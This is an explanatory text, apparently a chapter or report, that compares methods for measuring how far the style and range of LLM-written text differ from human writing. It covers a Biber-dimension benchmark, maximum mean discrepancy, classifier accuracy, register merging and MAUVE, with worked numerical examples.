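The score for dimension d is the average of the first difference, divided by the standard error of the second:

b_d = average(Δ_d) / SE(i_d)

The standard error measures how much the average human difference would vary by chance if the corpus had contained other texts of the same kinds. Milička and colleagues estimate it by resampling. They repeatedly draw texts at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and observe how much the average changes. For independent texts, the result is close to s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the human differences and n is the number of texts.

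Here is an invented example with four texts and one dimension.

| Text | First human part | Held-out human part | Generated | i | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sermon | 6 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| News report | −12 | −13 | −15 | −1 | 2 |
| Love story | 15 | 16 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Legal notice | −18 | −17 | −18 | 1 | 1 |

The average of Δ is 3, so the model's texts score three points lower than the human ones. The standard deviation of i is 1.5, which gives a standard error of 1.5/√4 = 0.75. The benchmark score is therefore 3/0.75 = 4. A positive benchmark score means the model's texts scored below the human ones.

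Milička and colleagues divide the shift by the human standard error because some dimensions naturally vary more within a text than others. A two-point shift can therefore be unimportant on one dimension and very large on another.

Finally, the benchmark treats the scores on all the dimensions as a vector and takes its length:

B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

If there were only two dimensions, with scores of 4 and 3, the length would be 5. Because the scores are squared, the largest shifts affect the length most. A model that scored 20 on one dimension and 2 on each of the other five would have a length of about 20.5, and so would a model that scored 8.4 on all six. These are very different failures, so the single number is mainly useful for a rough ranking.

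Even a model whose true average shift was zero would not score zero. If its differences from the human texts varied only as much as the differences between the human parts, chance alone would typically produce a length of about 2.4 with six dimensions. In English, the human parts themselves score higher than that because of the shift after the openings, which is considerable on Dimensions 1 and 4.

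### The average shifts in English

The English results cover 32 combinations of model and setting. Milička and colleagues planned to add GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but in August 2026 the Czech National Corpus still listed the first version of AI Brown, from July 2025, as the one to cite. The benchmark paper names a Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic never released. The Claude texts in the corpora come from Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

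The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, had the best overall score. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the two human parts. Davinci-002 also did very well, especially on Dimension 3, where most other models did poorly, but it still had significant shifts on Dimensions 1, 2 and 4.

GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode was much less consistent. It did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0, even though temperature had no systematic effect across the models. In this mode, the model continues a text without a chat format, but it is not a true base model because OpenAI had already tuned it.

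One seed, taken from a memoir, gives an example of a smaller and a larger shift. In it, the writer describes having used the word "hope" as a sort of apology in advance. The Llama base model continued in the same reflective, rather hesitant manner. GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and introduced a husband called Derek, who has a persistent cough. Milička and colleagues chose the passage to illustrate a successful and a less successful continuation, so it doesn't show how often either happens.

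The models tended to shift in the same directions, with most becoming more informational on Dimension 1, more explicit on Dimension 3 and less abstract on Dimension 5. The shift towards explicit reference was the most consistent and often very strong. The models hardly moved on Dimensions 2 and 6, so matching how narrative a text is seems fairly easy for them. The direction of the Dimension 3 shift, but not its size, depends on the benchmark's labels matching the signs in the tagger's output, since Biber's original scale ran the other way.

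The models share these tendencies but still differ in style. When Milička and colleagues grouped the models by the similarity of their six scores, models from the same company usually landed in different groups, and the Claude models were mixed in with GPT and Gemini models. Newer or larger models were not always better.

*Do LLMs write like humans* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, also used Biber's features and found larger differences from human writing in instruction-tuned models than in base models. The differences persisted in larger models. The agreement between the studies on base models makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to the BE21 seeds, although both rely on the same list of features.

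### Much larger shifts in Czech

In Czech, the best overall score was close to 40, for Claude 3 Opus at temperature 1. The worst models in English scored only slightly above that. Gemini 2.0 Flash at temperature 0 and DeepSeek V3 at temperature 1 shifted on all eight dimensions in Czech, whereas no model did so in English.

Again, most of the models shifted in the same direction. Their texts were more cohesive, more general and more forward-looking than human texts. They also tended to stick to a single theme, address the reader less and state facts rather than attitudes. On the first two dimensions, dynamic versus static and spontaneous versus prepared, the average shifts were small and had no common direction.

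The overall scores in the two languages are hard to compare because the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. In the invented example above, four texts with an average difference of 3 gave a score of 4. If 400 texts had the same average difference and standard deviation, the standard error would be 1.5/√400 = 0.075 and the score would be 40, ten times as high, even though the model would be no worse. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the standard error would give 2 in both cases.

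The Czech set has 676 texts and the English one 500, which makes Czech scores about 16% higher for the same shift. Czech scores also add up eight dimensions instead of six, which makes them about 15% higher again if the shift is equal on every dimension. Together these differences raise Czech scores by roughly a third, so the best Czech score of 40 would correspond to about 30 in English. That is still poor compared with the Llama base model's result. The real gap between the languages is probably large, though smaller than the published figures suggest, and its exact size is uncertain because the two sets of scales measure different things.

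The number of texts also affects the score within a language. The same shift would give a score for the 29 romances alone that is only about a quarter as high as the score for all 500 texts, so a low score for a single genre may reflect the small sample. The ranking of models within one language is safer, since nearly all of them continued the same number of texts.

The choice of models also affects the Czech results, because the published scores leave out models that failed, including both versions of Llama 3.1. Milička and colleagues report that the Gemini models sometimes fell into repetitive loops in Czech, so some of the shift measured for Gemini may come from repetition rather than from writing in the wrong register.

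Llama was excluded and davinci-002's output was mostly incoherent, so there was no usable Czech text from a base model. GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode scored about the same as its chat version. The Czech results therefore can't be used to separate the effect of instruction tuning on the shift from the effect of too little Czech training data.

### An average of zero

Suppose that three human texts score −10, 0 and 10 on a dimension. The table compares three invented models that continue them.

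| Model | Legal notice | Sermon | Love story | Average difference from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | −10 | 0 | 10 | – |
| Follows each seed | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Writes everything alike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps the extremes | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The second model has lost all the variety, and the third writes legal notices like love stories. Both have an average shift of zero and would get a perfect score on this dimension. The average shift is just the difference between the two averages, so any set of texts with the right average passes.

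Milička and colleagues count overly uniform continuations as a failure, but their formula doesn't depend on how varied the generated texts are. It divides by a standard error calculated only from the human texts.

The benchmark would probably detect a complete collapse. To go undetected, the model's single style would have to match the human average on all six dimensions. A tuned model is more likely to collapse to a recognisable style of its own, which would shift the average on at least some dimensions. Partial narrowing is more likely to go undetected, since it need not move any average much.

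A high (poor) score is also ambiguous. If a model made every text five points more informational, its score would be high even though the sermon, the news report and the love story would be as far apart as before. The overall score can detect that a model's style differs from that of human writing, but it does not measure range.

### What the scatterplots add

The Czech National Corpus' website, *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, also has a scatterplot for every model and dimension, which readers can open by clicking the corresponding cell in a table of average shifts. Each dot represents one text. When the human score is on the horizontal axis and the model's score is on the vertical axis, the dots lie along the diagonal if the model follows its seeds. A uniform shift moves all the dots up or down, and they form a flat band if the model writes everything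 alike.

The plots for davinci-002 look much like a uniform shift. The texts moved but stayed regularly spread out, with no obvious outliers and no strong differences between genres. The significant average shifts for davinci-002 therefore don't seem to involve a loss of range.

Milička and colleagues find a different pattern when they plot GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version against its completion mode. On the first two dimensions, the shift occurred mainly in humour, general fiction, mysteries and romances, while press and academic texts stayed roughly where they were. Fiction already lay towards the opposite end from the informational genres, so the chat version widened the gap between them. OpenAI had tuned both versions, so instruction tuning as a whole can't explain the difference. It might come from the additional chat training or from the instruction given with the seed.

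An average over the whole corpus dilutes a shift that is confined to some genres. In the Brown design, 126 of the 500 texts are fiction or humour. If all of these shifted by eight points and the rest stayed the same, the overall average would change by about two points. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that every genre had changed slightly.

The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed in another way. Some of its texts cluster at about −30 on Dimension 1 and 7.5 on Dimension 4, regardless of what the base model wrote for the same seeds. These texts are extremely informational and openly persuasive, an odd combination for a continuation of, say, a memoir. Milička and colleagues counted no refusals for this model in English, but looping may have caused the cluster.

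Such a crowd can change the average as much as a small shift in every text. If 50 of the 500 texts fell from 0 to −30, the overall average would drop by three points, just as it would if all 500 became three points more informational. In the first case, the model has lost its range for a tenth of the seeds and may have handled the rest without fault. The scatterplot clearly shows which case applies, and a researcher can then read the texts in the crowd to find out what went wrong.

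The long ChatGPT prompt had a large and fairly uniform effect across genres. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo came near the bottom of the English ranking, and its scores were closer to those of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own scores with the short instruction. Milička and colleagues attribute this to the persona that the prompt creates, and conclude that the difference between personas is quite large in English. In Czech, the same prompt came in the top quarter of the ranking.

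Besides changing the persona, the new prompt put the request to continue the text after the seed instead of before it, which may also have affected the responses. A fairer test would keep the request in the same place and change only the rest of the prompt. Still, the result suggests that a benchmark score should not be treated as a property of the model alone, since the same model scored very differently under different instructions.

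Readers who judge the scatterplots by eye may mistake a normal flattening of the cloud, relative to the diagonal, for a loss of range. Even when the same person wrote both parts of a text, an unusually chatty first part is often followed by a less chatty second one. If two sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.8, the line that best predicts one from the other has a slope of 0.8, below the diagonal's slope of 1. A model's cloud is therefore evidence of narrowing only if it is clearly flatter than the cloud for first human parts plotted against second, which Milička and colleagues provide for every dimension in both languages.

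## Comparing spread, tails and whole feature distributions

A model that writes everything alike can still match the human average, so researchers measuring range must also compare the distributions of scores. The simplest approach compares standard deviations and tails one measure at a time. Other methods compare dozens of features at once, which catches more differences but makes them harder to interpret.

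### Spread and tails on single measures

Ju and colleagues used several million Wikipedia articles and about 600,000 texts each from news sites and ELI5, a forum for simple explanations, in their comparison. For Wikipedia, each prompt contained the first 256 words of an article and an instruction to expand them into an article of at least 700 words. For news, the prompt contained the first 180 words and the minimum was 500. For ELI5, it contained only the thread title. Most of the results come from tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama models at temperature 1.

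One of the five measures rates each article's reading difficulty as a school grade level, based on sentence and word length. Ju and colleagues calculated the other four sentence by sentence. One counts the different grammatical relations in a sentence, another counts the different types of phrase, and a third measures how deeply the phrases are nested. The last, the Yngve score, is high for sentences that open with a long structure, such as "That the tenant had already left surprised nobody".

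We made 15 comparisons, using five measures on three kinds of text. The generated distribution was narrower in all of them except nesting depth in the forum answers. The human distribution had a long tail of high scores in 12 comparisons, and the generated tail was shorter in nine of those. In the other three, all for nesting depth, the generated text kept the long tail.

The grade levels show how little an average can reveal.

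| Collection | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, human | 12.6 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| News, Llama 2 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| News, Llama 3.3 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Wikipedia, human | 10.8 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 2 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 2.1 |

Llama 2's news articles have almost exactly the same mean grade level as human ones, but only a quarter of the standard deviation. However, the human standard deviation of 8.2 grades is suspiciously large for edited news. Ju and colleagues calculated grade levels on uncleaned text, where a list of headlines without full stops would count as one very long sentence. A few web pages like that could inflate the human figure considerably. The drop in standard deviation for Wikipedia, from 2.7 to 2.1, is probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

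Text length could also explain some of the narrowing. Llama 2's news and Wikipedia articles were longer than the originals, and a score averaged over more sentences varies less by chance. But length can't explain the forum results, because the generated answers were much shorter than the human texts (311 words on average for Llama 3.3, against 1,047 for the human texts) and their grade levels still varied less.

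The counts of grammatical relations and phrase types have a different weakness, because Ju and colleagues pooled the sentences of all the articles. A narrower distribution could therefore mean that the articles were more alike or that the sentences within each article were. A model's sermons could be distinct from its legal notices, yet the distribution would still be narrow if the sentences in each were of steady complexity. Ju and colleagues combined the nesting depths and Yngve scores by article, so these measures, like the grade level, reflect variety among texts more directly.

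Ju and colleagues also read some of the output. Llama 2 ended its Wikipedia article on the letter A by calling it "an important and versatile letter". The generated news articles tended to end like advertisements, and they quoted famous people, such as Warren Buffett, who did not appear in the originals. If most articles end the same way, the output has lost a kind of variety that measures of sentence structure would hardly detect.

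### How maximum mean discrepancy works

Comparing features separately can miss differences in how they combine. Suppose human texts have either many contractions and few nouns or the reverse. A model could match the human distribution of each feature exactly and still write texts with many of both, a combination found in none of the human texts.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole distributions and can detect this. It starts from a function called a kernel, which gives a similarity score to any two texts. Nieth and colleagues use a common type, the radial basis function or RBF kernel, which in its usual form is

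k(x, y) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the feature counts of texts x and y. The similarity is 1 if the counts are identical and falls towards 0 as d increases. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls, and Nieth and colleagues set σ from the median distance between texts.

For m human texts x and n generated texts y, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

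or, in words, the average similarity among the human texts, plus the average similarity among the generated texts, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, a human text resembles the generated texts as much as it resembles other human texts, and the terms roughly cancel. With an RBF kernel and unlimited data, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

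Here is a tiny example with one feature, a bandwidth of 1 and two human texts, which score 0 and 2.

| Generated scores | Similarity among human texts | Similarity among generated texts | Similarity between groups | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 (same) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 (no spread) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 1.4 and 3.4 (shifted) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The second model matches the human average but has no variety. MMD detects this, while the difference in averages is zero. But MMD is almost the same for the third model, which has the full human spread around a different average. A large MMD therefore shows that the distributions differ, but not whether the model has lost range. The similarity among the generated texts is more informative, because it rises to 1 when they are all alike and stays at the human level when they have only shifted.

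Two samples from the same distribution don't give exactly zero either. The formula compares every text with itself, which always scores 1, and this alone adds about (2/n) × (1 − average similarity) when both samples have n texts. With an average similarity of 0.5, that comes to 0.02 for 50 texts, 0.0025 for 400 and 0.0017 for 600. This explains why the human baseline falls steeply at first and then levels off as the samples grow.

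### Distances from human text in five registers

Nieth and colleagues applied MMD to Biber's 67 features, in samples of 600 texts. The human texts were transcribed British conversations, introductions to papers on computational linguistics, wikiHow instructions, stories from WritingPrompts and BBC news articles. Seven instruction-tuned open models generated counterparts at temperature 1 from descriptions of the texts instead of their openings. For a conversation, the description could include the speakers' ages, jobs and relationship, as well as where they were and what they talked about.

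In every register, the 95% range for the distance between two samples of human text ended at about 0.0025 or less. Every model was further than this from human text in every register, usually by so much that the human range is too small to see on the same chart. Relative to this limit, the models were much further from human text in conversation than in instructions.

No model was best in every register, so a single overall ranking would hide these differences. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were closest to human conversation, stories and news, although one of them has only 8 billion parameters. Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model, was closest to human academic introductions and instructions.

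The ranking for conversation stayed the same when Nieth and colleagues tried four other wordings of the prompt. They did not check this for the other registers. Even with human examples in the prompt, no model came within the human range. For conversation, Llama 3.1 8B did better with one example than with two or three.

To explain the distances, Nieth and colleagues compared single features and Biber's dimensions. All the models wrote longer words than people in every register, and their conversations were less involved than real ones. In conversation, they also used more constructions such as "the house in which we lived", where most people would say "the house we lived in". These are shifts in the average, which contribute to MMD whether or not the models' text is less varied than human writing.

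### Total spread across many features

Nieth and colleagues therefore measured spread separately. They standardised each of the 67 features so that its variance in the human texts was 1, then added up the variances, which gives a human total of about 67. The models' totals tended to be lower than the human total in academic writing, instructions, stories and news, but exceeded it in conversation.

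For academic introductions, the total amount of variation in the Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B texts was within the human range. Both sets were still too far from the human texts on MMD, so they must differ in the feature averages, in the combinations of features or in which features vary.

Much of the models' excess variance in conversation could come from a few bookish features rather than from a wider range of conversations. When people almost never use a construction in speech, its human standard deviation is tiny. If a model uses it occasionally, and its standard deviation is five times as large, that feature contributes 25 to the total instead of 1. The extra 24 would cancel out a halving of the standard deviation in 32 other features, each of which loses 0.75. The models did overuse at least one such construction. Comparing the variances feature by feature would show whether a few features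 account for much of the excess.

*Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025) found that human writing was more varied overall than generated writing. The study used RAID, a large collection for testing detectors of generated text, which covers eight kinds of writing, from poetry and recipes to news and abstracts. The generated texts came from eleven older models, up to GPT-4, which were given titles to write from. For each set of texts, Zanotto and Aroyehun averaged ten features, such as sentence length and emotional vocabulary, to find a central point. They measured every text's distance from that point and took the standard deviation of the distances.

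This is an odd measure of spread, because it would be zero if every text were exactly five units from the centre, even if they all lay in different directions. It also depends on the scale of each feature. Zanotto and Aroyehun don't mention standardising the features first, and one of the ten is text length in words. Their reported standard errors imply a standard deviation in length of roughly 320 words for the human texts and 94 for GPT-4 with random sampling, while most of the other features vary by around one unit or less. Unless they did standardise, their result mainly shows that people wrote some very short and some very long texts.

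Zanotto and Aroyehun repeated the analysis with embeddings that represent style, and the human advantage largely disappeared. Models tuned for chat varied about as much as people and more than their untuned versions. Li and colleagues found the opposite with style embeddings of OLMo's stories, where tuning reduced the variance. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, including the models, the prompts and the definition of spread, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

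Comparisons of diversity can also give opposite results for vocabulary and grammar. Bagdasarov and Alves (2025), in *Like a Human?*, found that in scientific texts people varied more in syntax, while models varied more in vocabulary. Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, found that on news, newer instruction-tuned models were less diverse than older untuned ones in both syntax and vocabulary, especially vocabulary. These findings are compatible, because newer models could vary less in vocabulary than older ones and still vary more than people. A claim that models are "less diverse" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the feature measured and what the models are compared with.

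All these studies compare one model at a time with texts by many people. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Language"* that a model's output is more like an idiolect, the language habits of one person, and that comparing it with writing by many people is an oversimplification. Six models given the same tasks in 2026 used contractions at rates from about 1,200 to over 30,000 per million words. Text collected from several models would therefore look more varied than text from any one of them.

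This point matters for claims about whether machines write more uniformly than a person does. It matters less for coverage, because people already use a single model for sermons, news and love stories, and coverage depends on whether that model can match the range of the many people who wrote such texts before.

Rudnicka and Juzek also cite a finding by Zamaraeva and colleagues that a human text is more similar to a generated text than to another human text. This can arise when generated texts cluster near the human average, so it doesn't show that they cover the range of human writing. For a single score, the average squared distance between two random human texts is twice the human variance. Between a human and a generated text, it is the human variance plus the generated variance plus the squared difference between the two averages. If the human standard deviation is 5, the generated one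 is 2.5 and the averages match, the average squared distances are 50 between two human texts and 31.25 between a human and a generated text.

### Classifiers as a test of difference

Researchers can also test for a difference by training a classifier to tell human texts from generated ones. They train it on some of the labeled texts and measure its accuracy on the rest. If there are equal numbers of each and the two distributions are identical, its accuracy will be about 50%. With 400 test texts, chance alone typically moves the accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, so 60% would be strong evidence of a difference.

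Accuracy also puts a lower limit on the size of the difference. Suppose a classifier labels a share p of the human texts as human, and wrongly labels a share q of the generated texts as human. Its accuracy a is the average of p and 1 − q, so

p − q = 2a − 1

An accuracy of 75% therefore means that the texts this classifier labels human are 50 percentage points more common in the human collection than in the generated one. The true difference between the collections may be larger, because a better classifier might separate them more sharply.

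*Do LLMs write like humans* used this method with long seeds in its main experiment. The researchers took 12,000 English texts from six categories, including academic writing, fiction, blogs and film scripts, and cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave the first chunk to six models, had each write another 500 words in the same style, and compared the results with the second chunk. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. The researchers kept only the 8,290 texts for which all six models gave usable answers. If the models failed more often on some kinds of writing, such as scripts full of swearing, the remaining texts would cover a narrower range than the original 12,000.

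A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, predicted which of the seven sources wrote each text from Biber's features. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its errors confused the larger and smaller versions of the same model. A classifier that always recognised human texts and the three model pairs, but guessed the size at random, would be right 57% of the time, so the random forest seems to have learned fairly little about size. It misclassified only 4.2% of generated texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as generated.

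Nieth and colleagues also found that models from the same family resembled one another. In Milička and colleagues' benchmark, models from the same company usually fell into different groups. These results don't necessarily conflict, because that benchmark mixed several generations of each company's models and used only six summary scores.

Random forests were typically 93–98% accurate at distinguishing human texts from those of a single model. A simpler method, which adds up weighted features, did about as well for the tuned models but reached only about 75% for the base versions of Llama 3. The researchers conclude that the base models differ from people partly in how features combine. A difference in spread might also contribute, since a decision tree can pick out texts that are unusually close to the middle and a weighted sum can't. In either case, the base models' averages seem closer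 to the human ones than the tuned models' averages are.

These accuracies depend on the texts being classified. The trained classifiers were much less accurate on abstracts of scientific papers, some written by people and some by GPT-3.5, and those trained on base Llama texts did no better than chance. The classifiers had mostly learned differences specific to certain models and registers.

A classifier's accuracy at telling model text from human text is a poor measure of how varied the model's text is, although high accuracy is often taken as a sign that models lack variety. For example, a single score might have a bell-shaped distribution in both collections. If the model's scores have the full human spread but average four standard deviations higher, the best possible classifier is right 98% of the time. If they have the human average but only half the human spread, the best classifier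 is right only about two times in three, even though this is the model that has lost variety.

Nieth and colleagues trained a classifier for each of five registers to distinguish model text from human text. The classifier for conversation was the most accurate, at 98.8%, and conversation was also the only register where the models' total variance was higher than that of human text. Accuracy for the other registers was between 92.0% and 95.4%. A single classifier for all five registers reached only 88.1%, which suggests that the way the models differ from human writing depends on the register.

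A classifier can even rely on a feature that varies less among human texts than among generated ones. Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, trained a random forest on the RAID texts. Its most useful feature was the type-token ratio, although the models' average was close to the human one. The human ratios were tightly bunched. RAID includes output from settings that always choose the likeliest word and settings that penalise repetition, and these produce very different ratios. Zanotto and Aroyehun report averages of 0.10 for looping GPT-2 text, 1.00 for a model that hardly repeated a word, and 0.64 for people. The generated texts varied more on this feature largely because some of them were broken.

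A classifier provides evidence about variety if its only inputs are measures of variety. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares sequences of texts written over time by people and by models. A classifier given only measures of how much each sequence varied identified the human ones with 94% accuracy. The models' texts changed less over time in meaning and emotional content than the human texts did, though their vocabulary was more diverse.

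### Differences between registers

Spread within each register is only part of a model's range. A model could write varied sermons and varied news reports and still fail to make the sermons sound different from the news.

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found roughly this kind of failure. They compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with texts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics. They counted 27 common function words, such as *the*, *of* and *not*, and used principal component analysis to find the two combinations that varied most across all the texts. The human essays and Wikipedia entries differed clearly on both. When asked for a 1,000-word student essay or encyclopedia page, ChatGPT produced two kinds of text that were indistinguishable on the first combination and differed only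 weakly on the second. Its essays were more like human Wikipedia entries than like human essays.

Within each register, however, ChatGPT's texts varied about as much as the human ones. The table gives the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores.

| Texts | First combination | Second combination |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| Human Wikipedia entries | 1.55 | 1.19 |
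| ChatGPT essays | 1.23 | 2.07 |
| ChatGPT encyclopedia entries | 1.29 | 1.62 |

Dentella and colleagues had not expected this, since many people wrote the human texts and a single model wrote the others. It is also nearly the opposite of what Ju and colleagues found. Their models kept registers distinct, and even exaggerated the differences between them, but varied less within each one.

The prompt explains part of the disagreement. When two plainer prompts asked for "a college argumentative essay" and "a Wikipedia article", ChatGPT's registers differed clearly, though less than the human texts did. Ju and colleagues gave their models more to work from, at least for Wikipedia and news, where the models saw the opening of the original. The two studies also measured different things, and a model could easily vary its function words without varying its sentence structure.

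The distance between registers probably matters as well. Rallapalli and colleagues averaged Biber's features for each combination of genre and source in RAID and plotted the averages. The points grouped by genre more than by source, so a model's recipes were more like human recipes than like the same model's poems. The models were given no opening text, which makes this quite a strong result. But poems, recipes and scientific abstracts differ from one another much more than essays and encyclopedia entries do, since both of those explain things to a general reader. Averages also can't show whether the models' poems were as varied as human ones.

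*Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (2026) examines two registers that are closer still, journal articles and textbooks. It compares 100 texts by ChatGPT with 100 by people, all in biology or history, on three dimensions, including the density of specialised information. ChatGPT was moderately successful with journal articles and noticeably worse with textbooks. Its biology textbooks often had the dense, technical style of a journal article, whereas human authors simplify for students.

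These results suggest that tuned models usually distinguish registers that are far apart but tend to merge neighbouring ones, often into the denser and more formal of the two. The evidence for merging comes entirely from ChatGPT, in one case a 2023 version, and from prompts that only named the kind of text. A model given 500 words of a textbook might well keep to the textbook's simpler style. Testing this would require a reference corpus with closely related registers and enough texts in each to measure the gap between them.

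## Comparing text embeddings with a single score

Counting grammatical features reveals only the differences that researchers thought to count. Ju and colleagues had to read Llama 2's news articles to discover that they tended to end like advertisements. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts, can avoid this problem. Researchers still often compute them with GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI model that assigns 1,280 numbers to each text. Because the model learned from many kinds of text, these numbers depend on wording, subject, tone and structure together, including habits that nobody has listed.

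Embeddings are harder to interpret than Biber's dimensions. A legal notice scores low on Biber's first dimension because it has many nouns and no contractions, which anyone can check. The numbers in an embedding have no such meanings, so if the embeddings of a model's sermons lie far from those of human sermons, the cause may be register, subject, length or even spacing.

### How MAUVE works

MAUVE is a popular score for comparing two collections of embedded texts. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to reflect two kinds of error: writing text that people would not write, and failing to write text that they would. The calculation has six steps:

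1. GPT-2 Large reads each text, and the analyst keeps the network's internal state at the last token as the embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the human and generated texts together into groups with similar embeddings. Pillutla and colleagues used 500 clusters for 5,000 texts of each kind.
3. The analyst counts the texts in each cluster. This gives two histograms, P for the share of human texts in each cluster and Q for the share of generated texts.
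4. The analyst mixes the histograms into a third, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ lies between 0 and 1.
5. The analyst calculates how far P and Q each diverge from R.
6. Varying λ traces a curve, and the area under it is the score. It is 1 if the histograms are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap.

The measure in step 5 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For P it is

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(j) ln(P(j) / R(j))

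where the sum runs over the clusters j. It is zero if P and R are identical and positive otherwise. The mixture is necessary because KL(P‖Q) is infinite if even one cluster has human texts but no generated ones. R always contains some of P, so the divergence from P to R stays finite.

Suppose there are only two clusters, and human texts fall equally into both, so P = (0.5, 0.5). The model prefers the first, with Q = (0.9, 0.1). The equal mixture is R = (0.7, 0.3), and the divergences are

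KL(P‖R) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

KL(Q‖R) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

MAUVE turns each divergence into a number between 0 and 1 by calculating exp(−5 × divergence). The 5 only sets the scale. Here this gives about 0.65 for P and 0.56 for Q, which together make one point on the curve. Repeating the calculation for other values of λ produces the rest of the curve, and the area under it is about 0.67.

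KL(P‖R) rises when the model misses regions of human text, because P(j) is then well above R(j) in those clusters. KL(Q‖R) rises when the model fills clusters that people seldom use. The two are not independent, because a model that avoids one cluster must put more of its texts in others. Suppose people write ten registers equally often, each with its own cluster, and a model writes nine of them equally often and never the tenth. At the equal mixture, KL(P‖R) is only 0.021 and KL(Q‖R) is 0.051, even though the model's only fault is omission. The ends of the curve show an asymmetry that the area does not. As R approaches Q, KL(P‖R) grows without limit, whereas KL(Q‖R) never exceeds 0.105 anywhere on the curve.

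### What MAUVE responds to

Pillutla and colleagues had versions of GPT-2 continue web pages from their first 35 tokens. For the largest version, always choosing the most likely token produced repetitive text that scored 0.02. Sampling from the model's own probabilities scored 0.88, and excluding the least likely tokens raised the score to 0.94. Scores rose with model size and fell as the texts grew longer, which matches the common view that larger models write better text and that quality drops with length.

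MAUVE's ranking of eight combinations of model and sampling method had a correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of which continuations seemed more human. However, the raters compared two continuations at a time and never saw a whole collection, so their agreement is good evidence that MAUVE reflects the quality of typical texts but hardly evidence about range. Leaving out unlikely tokens can improve quality while reducing range. For a small version of Grover, a model that writes news, it slightly reduced the amount of text unlike human writing but made the coverage of human text worse.

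In the original experiments, each text included its 35-token opening, which was the same in the human and generated versions. Including a 500-word seed would make the collections look much more alike than they are, so an analyst should embed only the continuation.

*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) investigates why MAUVE agrees with human ratings. The paper keeps MAUVE's clusters but replaces the area under the curve with older divergences, some of which agree with the ratings slightly better. MAUVE's agreement with the ratings therefore depends more on the clusters than on the curve. Clustering also discards information, because differences between texts in the same cluster don't affect the score.

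To find out what the clusters capture, Pimentel and colleagues altered 2,500 human web texts and compared them with 2,500 others. Shuffling the words or removing common ones such as *that* and *so* made the altered texts look very different from the others. Removing every *a*, *an* and *the* had almost no effect, and the resulting text scored closer to human writing than GPT-2's output did. This is worrying for the study of registers, which often differ in how frequently they use small words.

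The clusters also depend on the texts the algorithm learned them from. Clusters learned from general web pages predicted a text's author or topic poorly, but clusters learned from collections that differed in author or topic predicted them reasonably well. A set of continuations ranging from sermons to legal notices would probably produce clusters that partly follow register. A researcher can check this by listing the genres in each cluster, which also restores a little of the lost interpretability.

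Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, tested MAUVE on collections of real web texts that they had altered or selected in known ways. They compared each collection, which had 512 texts of 128 tokens, with 512 other real texts.

| Collection | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| 512 different texts | 0.960 |
| 256 texts, each used twice | 0.887 |
| 64 texts, each used eight times | 0.057 |
| The most predictable quarter of a larger set | 0.934 |
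| Every text with a short passage from another spliced into the middle | 0.958 |
| Every text with doubled spaces | 0.073 |

The score clearly detects a collection made of a few repeated texts. It fell to 0.004 when Jiang and colleagues repeated one article with different names and numbers. But mode collapse is often less obvious, and keeping only the most predictable quarter of the texts better imitates a model that has lost its unusual ones. This lowered the score by less than 0.03, while doubling the spaces, which a reader might not notice, lowered it by nearly 0.9. A good MAUVE score is therefore weak evidence that a model covers the tails of human writing. The loss might be easier to detect in longer texts, because passages of 128 tokens leave little room for differences in register.

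### Sample size, length and position

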